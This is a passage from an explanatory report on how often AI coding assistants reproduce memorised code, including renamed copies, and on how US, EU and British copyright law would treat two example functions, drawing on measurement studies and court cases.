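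The most recent figures come from *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026), in which 13 models built 186 whole software projects from written specifications. Each project had an existing public counterpart, but the models worked offline in an empty folder, so anything they copied came from memory. *E2E-SWE* measured the share of 12-token runs in the new code that also occurred in the original. For Claude Fable 5, this share was above 50% on 30 projects (16%) and above 75% on 13. It was above 50% on 25 projects for Claude Opus 5, 24 for Claude Opus 4.8, four for Kimi K3, two for Claude Sonnet 5 and none for the other eight models.

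Those eight models had the same specifications as the five whose closest outputs matched the originals by 90% or more, but each model's highest overlap on any project was between 11% and 33%. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 61% of the projects successfully without exceeding about 14% overlap on any of them. So the specifications didn't require code that matched the originals by 90% or more.

### What renaming does to the counts

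Whether a renamed copy appears in these figures depends on the measure. The two versions of Function A make a convenient test.

BLEU, the measure that Meeus and colleagues used for near-verbatim copies, combines the shares of matching runs of one, two, three and four tokens. The AI version of Function A scores about 0.31, below their cutoff of 0.75. *E2E-SWE* uses 12-token runs and describes no normalisation of names. The AI version scores zero on that measure because the longest run it shares with the original is five tokens. Under *LiCoEval*, it passes the tests for length and complexity. It also passes the text test, because changing one token into another counts as a single edit and about 70% of the tokens are unchanged. It fails only because Function A has no comments. JPlag and Dolos both give it the maximum similarity score.

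| Study | What counts as a match | Are renamed copies included? | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | JPlag or Dolos above 50% | Yes | 61% to 75% chance of at least one in 50 generations (commercial products) |
| Xu, Gao and colleagues | Text similarity above 60% and an identical comment | Some | 0% to 2.2% of functions |
| *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses* | JPlag above 70% | Yes | 1.5% of methods on average, 3.4% for the best of five |
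| Meeus and colleagues, near-verbatim | BLEU of at least 0.75, reference model doesn't match | Rarely | 0.3% to 1.0% of functions |
| Meeus and colleagues, functional | Same behaviour on at least 80% of inputs, BLEU below 0.75, reference model doesn't match | Yes, along with restructured code | 0.3% to 3.4% of functions |
| Ding and colleagues | More than half of 12-token runs match | Rarely | 0% to 16% of projects |

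These rates can't be ranked because the models, prompts and units differ. Comparisons within a study are safer. In Meeus and colleagues' tests of OLMo-3-32B, text matching missed 92% of the functions whose behaviour the model reproduced. Many of these had a different structure as well as different names, so the figure doesn't isolate renaming. An older study of a small code-completion model comes closer to doing so. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* reports that about 10% of the model's predictions were Type I clones of training code and about 80% were Type II. Counting renamed code raised the rate several-fold, although the share of clones fell sharply for more complex predictions. Many of the short predictions were presumably code that anyone would write.

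*Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* also found that most memorisation in code models is "fuzzy", meaning that the output is close to the training data but not identical. A study that counts only exact matches therefore gives roughly a minimum for the amount of copying. A study that ignores identifier names catches more copies but also more coincidental matches, and needs a reference model or a set of unseen programs to tell them apart.

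### What makes a copy more likely

Models are more likely to reproduce code that has many near-duplicates in their training data. Meeus and colleagues counted near-duplicates of each Python function in the data that OLMo-3-32B trained on. Functions that the model reproduced nearly word for word had 4.8 textual near-duplicates on average, compared with 0.2 for functions it didn't reproduce in any form. Functions that it reproduced only in behaviour had few textual duplicates but about 83 that did similar things in different words, compared with 14. *LiCoEval* deliberately used widely reused files, so its rates are probably too high for code that exists in one obscure repository. Such code can still be copied, though, since models memorise some rare snippets too.

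Duplication also makes the source harder to identify. If forty projects contain the same function, the model may have learned it from any of them, and the claimant may not have written it first.

Evidence on the effect of model size is mixed. OLMo-3-32B reproduced the behaviour of 20% to 70% more functions than the 7-billion-parameter version, depending on the data. Yu and colleagues saw little difference between models whose sizes differed by a factor of about ten.

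Matches are much more likely when the prompt contains enough of the original. In the copyleft study, adding the rest of the surrounding class raised the share of matching methods from 1.48% to 9.73% on average, and from 3.35% to 19.50% for the best of five answers. For 631 methods already known to be at risk, including even the trivial methods that read and set a class's variables raised the average rate from about 4% to 10%. Some of this increase may be legitimate, because an honest programmer can also see from the surrounding code which helper functions to call.

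Yu and colleagues found no significant relationship between prompt length and similarity, but their prompts averaged only 13 tokens and didn't vary much. A few extra words of comment are unlikely to identify a particular program, whereas a whole class with distinctive method names may identify one almost uniquely.

Asking repeatedly raises the chance of getting at least one copy. Copilot and Codex each had more than a 90% chance of producing a match within 100 generations. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choices more random, reduced copying only a little. Among methods that had already produced a very close match, the number whose best answer was more than a 70% match fell from 156 at the default temperature of 1 to 132 at the maximum of 2.

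### Whether ordinary users would get copies

One objection to these experiments is that the researchers designed their prompts to elicit copies. Ordinary users don't paste in the header, imports and exact description of somebody else's function and then ask for the body. If a copy appears only after the user has supplied much of the original, the experiment is weak evidence of what happens when someone types "write a function that parses durations".

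This criticism of the rates is fair, because most of the studies built their prompts from existing programs, and the copyleft results show how much difference that makes. Neither 19.5% nor even 1.5% is a reliable estimate of the chance that the next function an assistant writes will be a copy.

It's less convincing as an argument that ordinary users are safe. The prompts in *E2E-SWE* contained no source code from the original projects. They described what the software should do, typically in about 17,000 characters, and people wrote them with the help of a language model. Companies now routinely give coding agents documents like these. Three models still reproduced more than half of the 12-token runs in 24 to 30 projects. The descriptions came from real projects, so a user who wants something that doesn't exist yet would presumably see fewer copies, but someone who asks for a replacement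 for a popular library might see just as many.

Some ordinary situations also resemble the contrived prompts. A programmer working on a modified version of an open-source project has the original's surrounding code open, and an assistant that completes code will use it as context. If a user has already accepted a few copied functions, the assistant will use those as context too, which makes the next copy more likely.

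The average rate matters much less in a dispute over one particular function, because the investigator has the output and perhaps the prompt. If the prompt was short and general, distinctive details in the output must have come from elsewhere. If the user typed in half of the original code, the prompt is itself evidence that the user had access to that code.

### Applying this to Functions A and B

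Suppose the author of Function A finds the AI version in a stranger's program. All three of its quirks are evidence of copying. The order of the three tests is the weakest, because there are only six possible orders and two programmers could easily choose the same one. The pointless conversion to a whole number is stronger, because people rarely make the same unnecessary choice in the same place. The cap of 90,061 is the strongest, and works much like Rural's fictitious subscribers.

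A careful judge would still look for innocent explanations. The number contains one of each unit, so a programmer might use it to test a duration parser, but there is much less obvious reason to use it as a limit. The stranger's prompt may have asked for that cap, in which case its appearance in the output isn't evidence that the model copied it. Both versions could also derive from a third program, so the author of Function A should produce a dated history showing the function being written.

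Bayes' rule shows how much the constant contributes. It multiplies the odds of copying by the chance of seeing the evidence if there was copying, divided by the chance of seeing it if there wasn't. Suppose the judge starts with a 1% chance that the output came from Function A, a copy would keep the cap nine times out of ten, and an independent programmer would choose it once in a million. With these invented numbers, the odds go from 99 to 1 against copying to about 9,000 to 1 in favour. If an independent programmer's chance of choosing the cap were one in ten thousand, the odds would still be about 90 to 1 in favour.

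The investigator can then look for how the assistant got the code. If the session log shows that the assistant opened Function A, the question is settled. If the log doesn't show this, the investigator can search the training data for the function and its duplicates, and repeat the stranger's request offline to see whether the output contains 90,061 again. A model trained before Function A was published would make a good comparison. Meeus and colleagues found a close parallel in OLMo-3-32B, which reproduced values for particular cities that were hard-coded in a function in its training data. The reference model wrote unrelated logic when given the same opening.

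For Function B, access is almost certain but proves almost nothing, because any code model or programmer has seen binary search many times. Suppose a copy would match after normalisation nine times out of ten and an independent solution one time in ten. A match would then raise the chance that the output came from this author's file from the same 1% to only about 8%. Repeated prompting won't help, because a model will write much the same function every time whether or not it has seen the file. Function B also doesn't meet the *LiCoEval* standard, since its body has only ten lines and no comments.

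A session log could still give the author good proof of copying in fact, if it showed that the agent had opened Function B's file and written out the renamed version straight afterwards. But like Rural, the author would then have proof that someone had copied material that copyright may not protect.

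## Deciding whether the copying infringes in the United States

To win, the author must prove both that someone copied the code and that the copier took enough protected expression. US courts call the second requirement substantial similarity. The term is confusing because similarity also helps to prove copying. Unprotected details such as shared mistakes count as evidence of copying, but not toward substantial similarity. With computer programs, most courts remove everything that copyright doesn't cover and then compare what is left.

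### Why small edits are a weak defence

Learned Hand (1930) explained in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures Corporation et al* that copyright can't be limited to the exact text, because then "a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". His court, the Second Circuit, later quoted this passage in its leading software case.

The playwright who sued in *Nichols* lost, though. Her play and the defendant's film were both comedies about a Jewish family and an Irish family whose children marry. Hand pointed out that one can describe any play in more and more general terms until only its subject remains. At some point the description becomes an idea that anyone may use, and he thought nobody would ever be able to say exactly where. But a quarrel between two fathers, a marriage, grandchildren and a reconciliation were clearly just an idea.

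Hand's *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures Corporation* (1936) is closer to a case about renaming. The film *Letty Lynton* renamed the main characters of the play *Dishonored Lady* and didn't take its dialogue. Both were about a woman who poisons her lover, and both drew loosely on a real trial of 1857. The studio had also bought the rights to a novel about that trial. But the poison was arsenic in the trial and the novel, and strychnine in the play and the film. The play and the film also shared several other details. The lover sings a Gaucho song and reaches for the telephone as he dies. The woman wipes away her fingerprints, and another man saves her by saying that she spent the night with him. Hand held that such details, in the same order, were the playwrights' expression and that the film infringed, regardless of how much of it was the studio's own work.

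This reasoning fits Function A fairly well. The AI version has five new names, but it keeps every statement in the same order, including steps the task doesn't need. The reasoning is harder to apply to programs than to plays, because much of a program's arrangement follows from its job, while a playwright can arrange a murder in almost any way. Judge Walker (1992), in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.*, illustrated the difference by comparing a story about Humpty Dumpty with a recipe for scrambled eggs.

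### Software cases with heavier edits

Defendants in the best-known software cases changed much more than identifiers, and some of them still lost. In *Whelan v. Jaslow* (1986), the defendants wrote their version of a program for dental laboratories in a different programming language. The Third Circuit held that their version infringed because it had the same structure as the original. Other courts have since criticised the reasoning, which treated almost everything except the program's overall purpose as expression.

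*Atari Games v. Nintendo* (1992) is more useful. Nintendo's consoles ran a program that locked out unauthorised game cartridges, and Atari wrote its own program to get past the lock. Atari used a different processor and programming language, but its program reproduced instructions from Nintendo's program that it didn't need. The Federal Circuit, a court that mainly hears patent appeals, upheld a preliminary injunction against Atari. The unneeded instructions resemble the pointless conversion to a whole number in Function A.

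In *Altai*, the court found that a program containing copied code infringed but its rewritten version didn't. In 1984, a programmer named Claude Arney left Computer Associates for its competitor Altai and secretly took the source code of a Computer Associates program, ADAPTER. He used it to write a similar component for Altai, OSCAR 3.4, and about 30% of the code came from ADAPTER. After Computer Associates sued, Altai locked Arney's copy away, and eight programmers who hadn't worked on the original OSCAR spent about six months rewriting the copied parts. The rewritten version, OSCAR 3.5, contained none of ADAPTER's code. Altai was liable for $364,444 over OSCAR 3.4 and dropped its appeal on that point.

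A renamed copy keeps every statement of the original, so it is much closer to OSCAR 3.4 than to OSCAR 3.5. If translating a program into another language doesn't avoid infringement, changing only the names shouldn't either. But this argument helps only an author whose code contained protected expression.

### Abstraction, filtration and comparison

Computer Associates argued that OSCAR 3.5 still had ADAPTER's structure, so the court had to decide how much of a program's structure copyright covers. It answered with a three-step test that the Ninth Circuit and several other courts have adopted.

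In the first step, abstraction, the court describes the original program at several levels of detail, from the individual instructions up to its overall purpose. This applies Hand's increasingly general descriptions to code and retraces the programmer's design steps in reverse.

The second step is filtration, in which the court removes whatever copyright doesn't protect at each level. This includes ideas, methods, and expression that has merged with an idea, which happens when the idea can be expressed in only one way or very few. If copyright covered the only way to express an idea, the author would in effect own the idea.

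Walker also applied the merger doctrine where efficiency limits a programmer's options. Even if a task has a hundred possible solutions, a programmer has little practical choice when only one or two are efficient.

The court also removes anything that outside constraints dictate. These constraints include the computer's hardware, compatibility with other programs, manufacturers' standards, the needs of the customer's industry and widely accepted programming practices. Lawyers call such material *scènes à faire*, after the stock scenes that some stories can hardly avoid, such as a German beer hall in a film about the Nazi period.

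Finally, the court removes material in the public domain, which anyone may use even if it appears in a protected program. Walker mentioned code that enters the public domain through "freely accessible program exchanges". Open-source code on GitHub usually doesn't qualify, because most open-source authors license their code and keep the copyright.

In the third step, comparison, the court considers whether the defendant copied any of the remaining expression and how important the copied part is to the original program as a whole. Walker allowed expert witnesses to help with this, because most judges and jurors can't read code. They need this help with renamed code, for example, because someone who doesn't program will mostly notice the different names.

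Courts don't always need all three steps. In *Oracle America, Inc. v. Google Inc* (2014), an early appeal in a long dispute over Java code in Google's Android phone software, the Federal Circuit explained that the full test applies to non-literal copying, but that a court can concentrate on filtration if the defendant admits copying a distinct piece of code word for word. A function with renamed identifiers is close to a word-for-word copy, but not identical. For a function of thirteen lines, it probably makes little difference whether a court applies the full test or concentrates on filtration.

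### Applying the test to Function A

At the highest level, Function A converts a duration into seconds. One level down, it reads the text one character at a time, collects digits, and adds to a total when it reaches a unit. Below that are the thirteen lines themselves. A court might filter them like this:

| Part of Function A | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Converting durations to seconds | Removed | An idea |
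| Reading characters and adding up units | Removed | A method |
| 60, 3600 and the letters h, m and s | Removed | Facts and common conventions |
| Python's keywords and punctuation | Removed | The language requires them |
| Testing minutes, then seconds, then hours | Uncertain | A free choice, but a very small one |
| The cap of 90,061 | Uncertain | Arbitrary, but only a number |
| The pointless conversion to a whole number | Uncertain | Not dictated by anything, but hardly creative |
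| The arrangement of all the statements | Uncertain | Other arrangements were possible, but this one is short |

Merger probably won't exclude all of Function A from copyright protection. The Federal Circuit judges merger by the options the original author had when writing the code, not those the copier had later. The independent version that uses a table of units shows that the author had other options.

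The cap is the best evidence of copying, but it may not help at all to show infringement. In *Gates Rubber v. Bando* (1993), the Tenth Circuit refused to protect constants in a program for designing industrial belts because they were scientific facts. That reasoning doesn't apply to 90,061, which isn't a scientific fact. But in *Mitel v. Iqtel* (1997), the same court found that a company's arbitrary choice of numbers for its command codes involved too little creativity for protection. The court in *Atari* was more favourable to Nintendo's arbitrary stream of data, because Nintendo had written a unique sequence of instructions to produce it and could have done so in many other ways. The cap is a single number, so it seems closer to the codes in *Mitel*. A court might also regard the cap as part of what the function does, since any program with identical behaviour would need it.

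The pointless conversion is more likely to survive filtration, because efficiency, compatibility and normal practice can't explain a line that does nothing. Clumsy code can therefore have more left after filtration than elegant code. But originality requires some creativity, and an unnecessary line may just be an oversight.

The author's best argument is therefore about the arrangement as a whole. *Feist*, the telephone directory case, recognised that an original selection or arrangement of unprotected parts can be protected. In *Satava v. Lowry* (2003), a case about glass jellyfish sculptures, the Ninth Circuit limited this protection to combinations whose parts are numerous enough, and selected and arranged with enough originality, to make the whole an original work.

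A court could rule for the author by treating the whole sequence of statements as one original arrangement. The comparison would then be easy, because the AI version contains all of it. The court could instead rule for the stranger by deciding that a few small quirks in thirteen lines don't amount to an original work. The stranger may have a slightly better case if the assistant reproduced only Function A. If it had also reproduced the twenty functions around it, each with its own quirks, the author's case would be much stronger.

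### Applying the test to Function B

Filtration removes nearly everything in Function B. Binary search is a method, so copyright doesn't protect it. Programmers normally write it with two boundaries, a midpoint and a loop, and returning −1 for a missing item is a common convention. The choice of `if` over `elif` is too minor to protect. That leaves nothing protected to compare, so the stranger wins even if a session log proves that the assistant copied the file.

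Function B's author might reply that merger doesn't apply because there are other ways to write a binary search, such as a function that calls itself on half of the list. That might work against a defence based only on merger. It doesn't help much against the argument that the code is standard practice, because a technique can be standard without being the only one available.

The age of binary search doesn't by itself help someone accused of copying an author's version of it, since a work can be original without being new. But the author's claim is almost useless, because everyone else can use earlier textbooks.

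### Whether the names count as expression

A Copyright Office regulation excludes "words and short phrases such as names" from protection, which suggests that renaming identifiers doesn't affect whether code infringes, though the dispute between Oracle and Google showed that the rule is more complicated. Google had copied the names of thousands of Java functions, along with their arrangement into classes and packages. The trial judge held that names could never have copyright protection.

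The Federal Circuit disagreed. It accepted that Oracle couldn't own a single name, but held that a creative arrangement of names could be protected. Java's designers called one function `Math.max` instead of `Arith.larger`, and they made thousands of choices like this. The court observed that the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* is also a string of short phrases. Function A has only five chosen names, all plain descriptions, so its author couldn't claim much protection for them. The names in a large program with an invented vocabulary might deserve more.

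Arguing that names are expression can hurt an author whose code someone else has copied and renamed, because the copier can reply that they left the creative part behind. If names have no protection, the copier took everything that might be protected. Function A's author should therefore focus on the statements.

This matters most where protection is thin, meaning that copyright covers only a narrow range of choices. The Ninth Circuit then requires the copy to be virtually identical to the protected work, as it did in *Apple v. Microsoft* (1994). The two versions of Function A are virtually identical if the court ignores their names, but the stranger can argue otherwise if the court treats the names as part of a protected arrangement.

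### Very short copies

Defendants often argue that they copied too little to matter, which lawyers call *de minimis* copying. The best-known software example is `rangeCheck`, a nine-line Java function. A Sun Microsystems engineer wrote it, later went to work for Google, and contributed two files containing it to Android. Oracle, which had bought Sun, sued Google over the function and the much larger body of Java names.

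Google admitted the copying but pointed out that the Java packages contained 2.8 million lines. The nine copied lines were about 0.0003% of that. The jury found infringement anyway, and the Federal Circuit upheld the verdict, rejecting the idea that infringement requires copying some minimum number of lines. Oracle's expert testified that an Android device calls `rangeCheck` 2,600 times just while starting up, so the jury could reasonably find that the function was significant.

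At thirteen lines, Function A is longer than `rangeCheck`, but the ruling gives its author only limited support. Google argued only that the amount copied was trivial, not that checking a range leaves too few choices for copyright to protect, so the court had no reason to decide whether `rangeCheck` would survive filtration. The victory also brought no money, because the parties had agreed on zero damages for `rangeCheck` and eight copied files.

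A defendant can succeed by arguing that function and efficiency left little room to write the program differently. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a chip maker had exactly copied a tiny program in Lexmark's printer cartridges that estimated how much toner was left. One version had 33 instructions and the other had 45. The Sixth Circuit overturned a preliminary injunction for Lexmark, partly on that ground.

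Courts measure the amount taken against the original work, so pasting Function A into a huge program doesn't make the copying trivial. The stranger's argument is stronger if Function A came from a large library.

### Who has to prove what copyright protects

Many disputes about short code will be close, so the result may depend on which side has to prove that the copied parts are protected. In *Compulife Software Inc. v. Moses Newman* (2020), a company that sells software for comparing life-insurance quotes accused a competitor of copying its code. The trial judge required Compulife to prove that the copied elements were protectable. The Eleventh Circuit ruled that the defendants had to prove that the elements were not protectable, as DisputeSoft, a firm that supplies expert witnesses, explains in *Judge Vacates and Remands Copyright Infringement Dispute Regarding Insurance Database*. The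 appeals court also found that the judge should have measured the copying against Compulife's work rather than the defendants'.

Compulife lost its copyright claim again at a second trial, but the Eleventh Circuit (2024) reversed that decision too, because the new judge hadn't considered whether the arrangement of the code was protectable. According to IP Update, the code's elements included entries for a customer's state, date of birth and sex. Copyright doesn't protect a request for someone's date of birth by itself, but the court thought the order and grouping of these elements might be creative. It compared them to the listings in a yacht guide, whose arrangement it had previously treated as potentially protectable.

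Under this approach, the author of Function A would have to prove ownership and copying, and the stranger would then have to show that the copied parts were unprotectable. The stranger could still do this easily for Function B with a few textbooks. For Function A, the stranger would have to show that the order of the tests, the cap, the extra line and their combination were all unprotectable.

Other courts may expect more from the author. In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2023), the Federal Circuit applied the law of the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The defendant had presented evidence that many of the elements it copied from SAS's statistics program were unprotectable. The court upheld the dismissal of the copyright claim because SAS hadn't identified what remained after filtration. An author who only submits the two functions and points out that they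 match could lose under that approach.

### Fair use

If the stranger did copy protected expression, he can still argue fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. A court decides whether it applies by weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market for the original.

The leading software case is *Google v. Oracle* (2021), in which the Supreme Court decided the larger part of the Java dispute. In a Java function, a line of declaring code gives the name and inputs, and the implementing code below it carries out the task. By the Court's count, Google copied about 11,500 lines of declaring code so that programmers who knew Java could easily write programs for Android. Google wrote nearly all of the implementing code itself.

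The Court ruled for Google by six votes to two. It assumed, without deciding, that copyright protected the declaring code, and then found that all four factors favoured fair use:

- Google had used the code to build a new platform for smartphones.
- Declaring code is closely tied to ideas and to programmers' habits, and so is further from the core of copyright than most programs are.
- The copied lines were only 0.4% of the 2.86 million lines in the relevant Java code, and Google needed them so that programmers could use their existing skills.
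- Android wasn't a substitute for Java in the market, and enforcing the copyright risked harming the public by limiting future creativity.

The assistant kept Function A's code and changed the names, which is almost the reverse of what Google did. Google wrote new code and kept the names because programmers needed them to use skills they already had. Nobody needs Function A's exact statements for that purpose, so the reason that helped Google most doesn't apply.

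The four factors produce a mixed result for Function A. The first counts against the stranger because the function has the same purpose in both programs, and it counts more heavily if he sells his. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court gave considerable weight to the fact that the use was commercial and shared the original's purpose. The second factor favours the stranger because the code is functional. The third depends on whether Function A is the whole original work or a small piece of it.

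The fourth factor may depend on how the author licenses the code. Someone who gives it away under the MIT licence probably loses no sales. But some owners offer software free under the GPL and sell separate licences to companies that don't want to share their own source, as Oracle did with Java. A renamed copy that lets a company avoid buying a licence would harm that market, although the harm from one thirteen-line function would be hard to measure.

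Fair use looks like a weaker defence for the stranger than arguing that Function A contains too little expression to protect. Fair use is also harder to predict, because courts decide it case by case.

### A defence for training doesn't cover the output

A developer copies code when it collects training data, and someone makes another copy when a memorised function appears in a new program. A court must consider each act separately, because they have different purposes and different effects on the market. News reports sometimes say that a court has found AI "legal" or "illegal" under copyright law when it has ruled only on training.

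Two California rulings from June 2025 illustrate this. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that using lawfully acquired books to train a language model was fair use. But the plaintiffs hadn't claimed that the model gave users infringing copies, and he said the case would be different if it had. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* also ruled for the developer on training and found no evidence that the model could reproduce a meaningful part of the plaintiffs' books. A programmer with an almost complete copy of Function A on the screen therefore can't rely on either ruling.

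The separation can also help users. Even if a developer had no right to train on Function A, the model's later outputs wouldn't all infringe. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a California judge dismissed a claim that all of a model's outputs infringed the books it was trained on, because the plaintiffs hadn't alleged that any particular output was substantially similar to their books. Function A's author would also have to point to a specific output.

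The most important appellate ruling so far also concerns training. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that ROSS had no fair use defence. ROSS had trained a legal search engine, intended to compete with Westlaw, on about 25,000 memos. Many of the memos used Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion. ROSS's product answered questions only with passages from the opinions, which aren't under copyright. The court stressed that the product wasn't generative AI and created no new expression.

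The Third Circuit ruled against ROSS even though its search engine gave users nothing that belonged to Westlaw, so a developer can't assume that non-infringing output will excuse its training. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties in other AI cases to test the court's reasoning almost immediately.

The ruling may matter indirectly for outputs because it treats the headnotes as original, even though editors kept them short and generally followed the language of the opinions they summarized. Someone who wrote a short function under tight practical constraints could cite the ruling in a dispute over AI-generated code. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got merger wrong, and a court that agreed would be less likely to protect something like Function A.

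The trial judge's method is also useful for near-copies. He found infringement for 2,243 headnotes after comparing ROSS's questions with the headnotes and the original opinions. Each question closely resembled the headnote but not the opinion that the headnote summarised, so the opinion couldn't explain the match. In a code dispute, a judge could compare the AI output with the claimant's function and with any textbook or standard that both might have drawn on.

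### What US courts have yet to decide

As of December 2026, no US court appears to have ruled on whether code written by an AI model infringes the copyright in an earlier program. *Doe v. GitHub* concerned missing copyright notices, and *ROSS* concerned a search engine that didn't write anything. The courts have left at least five questions open:

- whether a model's access to the original program counts as the user's access
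- how much expression must survive filtration before a short, renamed function infringes
- whether fair use can excuse an output that copies protected code, particularly when the user didn't know about the original
- whether the user, the developer or both are responsible for making the copy
- whether a model that has memorised a program is itself a copy of that program.

Cost may be one reason courts haven't answered these questions. American authors generally have to register their copyright before they can sue, and a lawsuit over a thirteen-line function would cost far more than the function is worth. The first ruling is more likely to come from a dispute over a whole library or product, where the code is valuable enough to justify a trial and much more of it could remain after the court filters out the unprotected elements.

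## Deciding whether the copying infringes in the European Union and Britain

If the AI version of Function A is sold in the European Union or Britain, courts there ask roughly what American courts ask: did someone copy the code, and did they take anything that copyright protects? But European law explicitly covers altered programs, requires courts to judge a short extract on its own merits, and has no general defence of fair use.

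### The right to alter a program

*Directive 2009/24/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), usually called the Software Directive, sets the EU's rules on software copyright, and member states apply it through their own copyright acts. A program is protected if it is its author's own intellectual creation. As in the United States, copyright covers the program's expression but not the ideas and principles behind it.

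Article 4 lets the owner control the program's copying, in whole or in part, its distribution, and its "translation, adaptation, arrangement and any other alteration". Renaming every variable is an alteration in the ordinary sense of the word. According to one of the directive's recitals (introductory statements that guide interpretation), transforming the form of the code without permission infringes.

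This wording covers a renamed copy more directly than American case law does. The author of Function A can rely on Article 4 instead of Learned Hand's argument that a plagiarist can't escape liability by making small variations. In practice the advantage is modest, because the US Copyright Act also gives authors control over any form in which their work may be "recast, transformed, or adapted", which presumably includes renaming. Under both systems, it is harder to decide whether the copied code contained anything protected.

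Britain adopted the same rules while it was in the EU and has kept them. Its Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats an "altered version" of a program as an adaptation, and making one requires the owner's permission. British courts generally still follow EU rulings from before 2021, although the higher courts can depart from them. British courts may consider later EU rulings but don't have to follow them.

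### What anyone may imitate

The most important limit comes from *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), an earlier round of the dispute that later reached the Federal Circuit. SAS sells statistics software, and its customers write scripts for it in a special language. World Programming built a competing product that could run those scripts. It had studied the manuals and a licensed copy of the software, but there was no evidence that it had seen the source code.

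The EU's Court of Justice held that a program's functions, its programming language and the format of its data files aren't forms of expression, so World Programming was free to imitate them. It reasoned that protecting functions would allow companies to monopolise ideas. But if World Programming had obtained the source code for the language or the file format and used it to write similar elements, the Court said, that could have been partial reproduction. So anyone can write a function that behaves exactly like Function A, but they might infringe if they do it by reworking Function A's code.

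The same distinction applies to much larger AI projects. *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes a developer who reportedly used Claude Opus 5.5 to help rebuild seven of Adobe's creative applications. According to the project's website, the new programs rely on public specifications and on observing how Adobe's software works, not on Adobe's code. If that is right, it is hard under *SAS* to object to the new programs for doing what Photoshop does.

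In *Sony v. Datel* (2024), the Court of Justice held that changing the values a running program keeps in its variables didn't infringe. Datel sold software that let people cheat at PlayStation Portable games, for example by using the turbo boost in a racing game without the usual restrictions. The software changed values that the game had stored in the console's memory and left the game's code alone. The court reasoned that the directive protects source code and object code, the version that a machine runs, because someone could use either to reproduce the program, which isn't possible with the values of its variables.

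*Datel* was about values in memory, not names in source code, so it does not establish that variables don't matter or that a programmer may freely rename them. Nor does it exclude the cap of 90,061 in Function A from protection, because the author wrote that number into the source. The Court's emphasis on the literal text of the code might help a defendant who had thoroughly restructured a program, but it does little for someone who kept every statement and changed only the names.

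### How short an extract can infringe

*Infopaq v. Danske Dagblades Forening* (2009) is the leading case on short extracts. Infopaq, a Danish media-monitoring company, scanned newspaper articles, searched them for its customers' keywords, and printed each keyword with the five words before it and the five after. The Court of Justice held that these eleven words could be a partial reproduction if they expressed the journalist's own intellectual creation, and left Danish judges to decide whether they did. The Court explained that single words can't qualify, but an author can be creative through the "choice, sequence and combination" of words.

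*Infopaq* helps the author of Function A because the test applies to the extract itself, regardless of its share of the original work. But the author had less choice than a journalist, who can replace almost any word in a sentence, because Python and the task determine many of Function A's tokens. In *BSA* (2010), a case about the screen displays of programs, the Court said that expression isn't original where technical function dictates it and there are so few ways to carry out an idea that the idea and its expression can't be separated. This rule is close to the American merger doctrine, and it probably defeats any claim over Function B.

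European law protects an original work just as strongly when its author had little room for creativity. The Court of Justice confirmed this in *Mio and konektra* (2025), a pair of furniture cases. It held that a later product infringes if it recognisably reuses the creative elements of the earlier one, regardless of the earlier product's degree of originality. American courts may instead require a virtually identical copy when protection is thin.

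### British cases on altered source code

In *Ibcos Computers v. Barclays* (1994), a programmer named Poole wrote a software package for agricultural machinery dealers. It had 335 programs, 171 files describing the layout of records, and 46 screen layouts. Poole left the company that owned the package and wrote a competing one called Unicorn, which a Barclays finance company marketed.

The two packages had the same spelling mistakes in their comments and the same pieces of code that served no apparent purpose. Poole attributed the similarities to his programming style. Mr Justice Jacob rejected this explanation and inferred that Poole had copied. Function A's pointless conversion would therefore also be good evidence of copying in a London court.

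Jacob then found that Poole had taken a substantial part of the original, both in individual programs and in the structure of the package. The British act requires this when someone copies less than the whole. He declined to use the American filtration test, which he thought unhelpful under the British statute. His reasoning is partly out of date because he gave weight to the programmer's skill and labour. Since *Infopaq*, British courts have asked whether the copied part expresses the author's intellectual creation, and hard work alone isn't enough.

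*Cantor Fitzgerald v. Tradition* (1999) involved much less copying. Programmers from Cantor, a bond broker, joined a competitor and took Cantor's source code with them. The trading system they built there had about 77,000 lines, only a few per cent of which came from Cantor. Cantor's lawyers argued that every copied line was substantial, because removing any part of a program may stop it from working.

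Mr Justice Pumfrey rejected this argument, which would have made a single line of almost any program substantial. He considered instead how much of the skill and labour in the original program the copied code represented, and found that only some of it was substantial. His approach is hard to reconcile with the American ruling on `rangeCheck`, in which the court gave weight to how often a phone runs the function. In an English court, the author of Function A would gain little by proving that a program calls it constantly, because what matters is the creativity that went into writing it.

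### Whether a model contains the works it has memorised

European courts have said more about memorisation inside AI models than about the code those models produce. In *GEMA v. OpenAI* (November 2025), GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, argued before a Munich court that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics by nine German authors and reproduced them without permission (Aera, *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*, 2026). The court agreed. According to Okoń's *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, its two main findings were that lyrics memorised in a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) are a reproduction, and that fragments of lyrics in its output are too.

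The court inferred memorisation by comparing the outputs with the lyrics, which were too long and complex to match by coincidence. The same inference works for Function A, with its odd cap, but not for Function B. The rest of the ruling is harder to apply to code. Hardly anyone doubts that copyright protects song lyrics, so the court could move almost directly from the match to a finding of infringement, while a short function might contain nothing protected. The judgment was also open to appeal.

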